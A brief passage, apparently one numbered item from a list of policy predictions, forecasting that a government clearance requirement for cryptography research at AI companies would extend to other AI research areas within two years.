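4. **Spread.** If the government requires clearances for cryptography research at AI companies, it will extend the requirement to at least one other area of AI research within two years. If it keeps the rule to cryptography, or drops it, the comparison with earlier secrecy systems will look weaker.
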